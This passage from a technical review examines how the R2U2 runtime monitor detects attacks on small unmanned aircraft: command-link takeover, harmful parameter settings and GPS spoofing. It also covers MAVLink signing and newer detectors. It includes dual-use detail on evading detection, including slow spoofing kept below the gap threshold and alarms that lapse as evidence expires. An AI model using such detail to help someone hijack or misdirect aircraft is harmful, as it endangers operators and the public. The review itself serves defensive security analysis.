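| 1280 | 4:16 | Bad packets leave the window (F1 true) | 0.40 | 0.99 |
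| 1400 | 4:40 | Flood of navigation commands (F3 false) | 0.95 | Almost unchanged |

The bad packets at step 550 raise the probability of an attack only slightly, because a poor radio link explains them well enough. The network therefore lowers its estimate of the link's health. When many recurring commands appear at step 980, an attack becomes the better explanation for both the commands and the bad packets. The network then raises its estimate of the link's health, even though it has no new information about the link's quality. The unusual commands at step 1060 are also consistent with an attack and raise its probability to 0.98.

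At step 1280, in the middle of the attack, the probability falls to 0.40. The bad packets are now more than 500 steps old, so F1 becomes true again, as if they had never arrived, and the network treats this as evidence against an attack. The probability stays low for 24 seconds, until the flood of navigation commands raises it to 0.95.

Those 24 seconds come just before the attacker takes control. If the operator's display showed an alarm whenever the probability exceeded 0.9, the alarm would appear at step 1060, disappear at step 1280 and return only when the flood began. The same combination of evidence would arise if an attacker connected without producing any bad packets. The network would then give a probability of about 0.40 before the flood, even though the attacker was already querying the aircraft.

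The probability drops again at steps 1510 and 1570, as the evidence from F4 and F2 expires. The flood was still within F3's window at both points. Moosbrugger and colleagues also count navigation commands as recurring commands, so the flood should have kept F4 false. The experiment seems to have used a narrower group of commands than the published definition.

A simple remedy for these drops would be to keep an alarm active until the operator or an on-board system clears it.

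The high values also depend on the network's high starting probability of attack, which is 0.5 before any evidence is included. The evidence at step 1060 raises this to 0.98, so that evidence is about 49 times as likely during an attack as without one. With a starting probability of 0.01, the same evidence would have produced only about 0.33. The changes in the table are therefore more informative than the absolute values, which nobody has compared with real attack rates.

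The network does not check the order of the attacker's actions. It uses no measurements of the aircraft's motion either, so this case does not follow the principle of matching a suspicious input with later behaviour. R2U2's probability of an attack reached 0.98 before the aircraft changed course, which would give an operator or an automatic defence some time to react.

The formulas took little time to write. For the harmful settings, both versions give an estimate of 10 person-hours for two formulas and about 30 to set up and run the simulation. For the takeover, Schumann and colleagues reported 6 hours for the formulas and 15 for the simulation in 2015, and Moosbrugger and colleagues reported 10 and 25 in 2017, with the filters included. Neither version mentions the probability tables in its estimates, though the team found them time-consuming and difficult to fill in. The estimates also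 leave out the work of adapting the rules to another aircraft.

### Attacks that leave the flight looking normal

In *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) argue that R2U2 cannot detect attacks that leave the aircraft's physical behaviour normal. They classify R2U2 as a physics-based method, meaning one that compares sensor data with a model of how the aircraft should move.

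Their example is the upload of a flight plan. The ground control station first announces the number of waypoints and then sends them one by one. A fault in ArduPilot, the open-source project that includes the DragonEye's flight software, once allowed an aircraft to accept fewer waypoints than announced. The aircraft then flew a mixture of the new plan and waypoints left from an earlier flight. A monitor of speed, pitch or position could register each leg of that flight as normal.

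The takeover network relied entirely on radio traffic, so describing R2U2 as physics-based is too narrow. But the objection applies to the harmful-settings rule, which does not trigger until the aircraft oscillates. It also applies to the published rules as a whole, because none compares the announced number of waypoints with the number received.

R2U2 could probably make that comparison if someone wrote the rule and had the signal processing unit do the counting. Amorim and colleagues built Platum, a system whose rule language includes such conditions. A rule can store the announced number and check each later message against it. Platum sits between the ground control station and the aircraft and forwards only messages that follow the rules, whereas R2U2 doesn't interfere with the messages and reports a diagnosis.

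The evidence for Platum is also limited. Amorim and colleagues tested it only in simulation and only on flight-plan uploads. They measured its speed and memory use, but not its success against a range of attacks. It added about 13 microseconds per message, compared with 57 for their earlier system. A harmful gain setting that follows the message rules would pass through unless someone had written a limit for that setting, so a monitor that watches the aircraft's response would still be useful.

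### What MAVLink offers now

MAVLink 2 can protect the command link with signed messages. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the ground control station and the aircraft share a secret 32-byte key. The sender uses the key, the message and a timestamp to calculate a 48-bit signature. The aircraft repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs. It also rejects messages with old timestamps, so an attacker cannot replay a recorded command.

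Signing would have blocked both attacks from a ground control station without the key, provided the aircraft refused unsigned commands. An attacker could still jam the link or flood it with packets that the aircraft would reject. R2U2 could use those packets as a warning that someone was trying to gain access.

Operators still have to turn this protection on. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the lack of required authentication by default as a weakness with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the documentation for another open-source flight program, the program accepts all messages until someone installs a key. After that, PX4 rejects unsigned commands on every link and blocks changes to the key while the aircraft is armed.

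On ArduPilot, signing does not protect connections that use the older MAVLink 1, and USB connections are exempt, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*. Neither program's signing encrypts messages, so an eavesdropper can still read commands and flight plans.

According to ArduPilot's *Security* page, users should expect a ground control station to have extensive power over the aircraft, including the power to disarm it in the air. The project often receives reports from people who crashed a simulated aircraft by changing its parameters. It generally does not count these as valid security issues, because it considers the ground control station trusted. Users can lock individual parameters, and locking the pitch gain would prevent the gain attack.

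A signature shows only that the sender holds the key, not that the command is sensible. An attacker who controlled the operator's computer could sign a harmful setting. Signatures also would not have stopped the command that erased the Predator's memory, because the operator sent it and would have signed it.

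## How the monitor infers GPS spoofing

The third attack targets the aircraft's GPS receiver. False satellite signals can lead an aircraft off course while its position data look normal, so R2U2 has to infer the attack by comparing GPS readings with those from other sensors.

### How the aircraft finds its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. The receiver needs at least four satellites because there are four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error (Betti Sorbelli, Conti and colleagues, 2020, *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks*). A clock error of one microsecond changes every distance by about 300 metres. Civil GPS signals are not authenticated, so a receiver may accept an imitation.

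The inertial sensors need no outside signal. The flight software can use their measurements of acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the aircraft has moved, but small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the calculated position 18 metres off after a minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

The flight software combines GPS and inertial data in an extended Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from imperfect measurements. The filter predicts the next position from the inertial data, compares it with the GPS position, and moves its estimate part of the way towards GPS, depending on how uncertain each source is. The "extended" version can handle motion that does not follow linear equations.

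If the GPS position and the inertial estimate disagree too much, the DragonEye's filter resets itself to the GPS position. That makes sense when the inertial estimate has drifted, but during spoofing the filter would adopt the false position. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), PX4 instead rejects the suspicious reading and treats a long run of rejections as a sign of spoofing or a sensor fault.

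### Jamming and spoofing

In jamming, a strong transmitter drowns the satellite signals in noise. The aircraft must then navigate by compass and dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed. It may miss its target or crash, but it does not receive a false position. In spoofing, counterfeit signals gradually overpower the real ones, and the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks valid.

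Spoofing became widely known through the CIA drone that Iran allegedly captured in 2011. An Iranian engineer claimed that jamming the command link had forced the drone into autopilot before the spoofing began. The drone allegedly landed at an Iranian airfield instead of its base.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin provided better evidence that spoofing works when they used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht at sea and a small unmanned aircraft. The Texas paper discussed detection only in theory, and Schumann and colleagues set out to demonstrate it on their Ironbird laboratory set-up.

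### A straight flight that was not straight

The planned flight was a straight line at constant altitude to a waypoint in the south-south-west. In the 2017 version, the false positions begin at step 2000, six minutes and 40 seconds into the recording, and move gradually towards the attacker's target.

The aircraft's own flight software diverts it. If false signals place an on-course aircraft ten metres west of its route, the software steers east until the reported position is back on the route. The aircraft is then ten metres east of its route, although its GPS data show it on course.

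R2U2 infers spoofing from the gap between the GPS and inertial estimates, because the true position is not available on board to check the reported one against. The navigation system calculates this gap separately for north and east. The gap grows when the inertial sensors register a turn that is missing from the false GPS track.

In 2015 R2U2 produced one true/false alarm for each direction, but Schumann and colleagues did not print the formulas. In 2017 Moosbrugger and colleagues used two thresholds per direction, because small gaps are common in ordinary flight and a large one is stronger evidence of an attack. Four observers check whether the north and east gaps have reached their lower and upper thresholds, and a Bayesian network uses the four results to calculate a probability of spoofing.

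The 2017 text uses the north signal in both east formulas, apparently by mistake, since the plots include a separate east signal. Anyone who copied the formulas literally could miss most of the attack, because the 2015 plots show the north gap on a scale that goes up to 10 and the east gap on a scale that goes down to −100.

None of the four formulas contains a temporal operator, so this diagnosis does not depend on the order or timing of events. R2U2 checks the current gap against fixed limits and passes the results to the network.

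Moosbrugger and colleagues report a high probability of spoofing during the attack, but do not give its value or the delay before detection. Like the other demonstrations, this was a single run with largely guessed probabilities. Both versions give estimates of 10 person-hours to develop the model and about 45 to set up and run the simulation, the longest set-up time of the three cases.

### What a gap can and cannot show

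A faulty accelerometer can produce the same gap as spoofing, and so can poor GPS reception, for instance among mountains or tall buildings. The network described in 2017 has spoofing as its only hidden cause, so it cannot compare these explanations the way R2U2's altimeter example does.

The two thresholds may also make the network overconfident. Any gap above the upper threshold is also above the lower one, so in that case the lower-threshold result adds no information. If the network treats the two results as independent, as its simple structure suggests, it counts the same evidence twice.

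Suppose, as an invented example, that the gap exceeds the lower threshold 90% of the time during spoofing and 10% of the time otherwise, and exceeds the upper threshold 60% of the time during spoofing and 2% otherwise. If the probability of spoofing starts at 1%, a gap above both thresholds should raise it to 23%. A network that treated the two threshold results as independent would raise it to 73%.

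Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier combine ambiguous gaps with more evidence, such as an earlier loss of satellite signals, sudden changes in those signals or another attack. The Iranian engineer's account suggests one possible rule, which would infer spoofing when the command link fails and a growing gap follows within a few minutes. Such a rule would use R2U2's temporal logic, but neither version tests one for spoofing.

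Signal strength would be especially useful for detecting spoofing, because taking over a receiver usually changes the power or noise of the received signal. Schumann and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their model monitored the quality of the GPS signal. Moosbrugger and colleagues dropped the word "quality" and said that their simulations did not include a realistic signal-to-noise ratio for the false signals. R2U2's filters and observers could detect a steady rise in power or a sudden drop in that ratio, but the team left these checks to future work.

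Once the filter resets to the false GPS position, the gap disappears and the observers return to normal, even though the aircraft is still off course. Neither version reports whether this happened in the experiment.

### Deception slow enough to stay under the threshold

The filter's corrections also help a patient attacker. In a simplified example, the filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the GPS position at every step, and the false signals shift that position by 10 centimetres per step. The gap grows until the filter's correction matches the shift, which happens at one metre:

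gap = shift per step ÷ fraction corrected = 0.1 m ÷ 0.1 = 1 m

With a threshold of five metres, R2U2 would never raise an alarm, even though the reported position would be 300 metres from the true one after ten minutes. A real filter also corrects its estimate of speed, which can further reduce the gap that R2U2 checks against the threshold.

Betti Sorbelli and colleagues describe the same weakness in Kalman filter checks that look at one moment at a time, which detect only crude spoofing. They discuss a method that tests the errors accumulated over a longer period and worked in simulated attacks. R2U2 could do something similar with its moving average, since averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a persistent gap in one direction. It would have to average the signed gap, whereas the 2017 design takes the absolute value before comparing the gap with the thresholds.

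According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), detectors of this type respond well to sudden jumps but still miss slow drift until it is large enough to affect the position estimate. Lower thresholds would catch slower attacks but cause more false alarms when reception is poor.

### Interference and detection in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article. Pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of the interference events detected each month between December 2025 and May 2026, according to workshop slides from ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency.

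Interference also varies greatly by region. In April 2025 it affected more than 27% of flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden, and over 40% in some areas, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. (GNSS means satellite navigation systems in general, including GPS.) The 2017 network starts with a 0.5 probability of spoofing wherever the aircraft flies. Designers could improve it by using local figures instead, although airliner data may not fit small aircraft at low altitude.

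Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, compare the main defences for small unmanned aircraft:

| Method | Spoofing it can counter | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signal checks | Crude | Careful imitations pass |
| Cryptographic authentication | All types | Needs authenticated signals and a suitable receiver |
| Comparison with other sensors | Crude to sophisticated | Inertial sensors drift, and cameras need visible features |
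| Learned detectors | Sophisticated | Need varied training data and computing power |

R2U2's gap check is a simple form of sensor comparison. Authentication would let the receiver reject spoofed signals directly, but Sharifi and colleagues write that authenticated signals remain largely unavailable to civilian operators.

Many signal checks also need data that small receivers do not provide. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, found this to be a major obstacle on smartphones. Android phones do report the receiver's automatic gain, which falls when extra radio power arrives. If an aircraft's receiver reported it too, R2U2 could use a sudden fall as supporting evidence of spoofing.

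Learned detectors can detect slow spoofing without a fixed limit on the gap. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) used a neural network that estimates how well a flight is likely to go. Their detector continually calculates the probability that the pattern of these estimates has changed. In their experiments with gradual spoofing, it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than conventional detectors. R2U2's formulas are easier to inspect because an engineer can see exactly which limit triggered an alarm.

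### Allowing for attacks that raise no alarm

When a gap stays below R2U2's thresholds, the Bayesian network treats this as evidence against spoofing. The monitor in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) still allows for false measurements when no alarm sounds. It tracks an intruding drone from outside and estimates the risk that the drone is in or near a no-fly zone.

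The monitor receives frequent position measurements that an attacker might falsify, and less frequent ones that are noisy but protected. It updates its running estimate using only the protected measurements. For each vulnerable measurement, it evaluates every falsification that fits both the expected noise and a known physical limit, then reports the highest risk any of them would imply.

Rules written in probabilistic signal temporal logic then check how these risks change over time. For example, a rule can check whether the risk stays above 65% throughout a period. Persistent or repeated high risk triggers the most serious of four warning levels. R2U2 instead evaluates its temporal rules first and then calculates a probability. Adding temporal rules about that probability could keep a warning active through a brief dip like the one in the takeover demonstration.

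In simulations, Yan and colleagues compared their monitor with a version that allowed for falsification only after an alarm. When no alarm had sounded, the simpler version underestimated the risk in 28% of assessments, and the full monitor did so in about 0.006%.

Another of their simulations is directly relevant to the DragonEye, whose filter uses the same GPS data that R2U2 is meant to check. The range of falsifications under consideration included the real one at least 99% of the time when only protected measurements updated the filter, but 53% of the time in a test with strong concealment where the filter also used attacked measurements.

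The flight tests used a small quadrotor in an arena two metres across, with a motion-capture system supplying its position. The DragonEye has no protected source of horizontal position, which the method would need. A camera might provide one. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists comparing the reported coordinates with camera images among the easier ways to detect spoofing.
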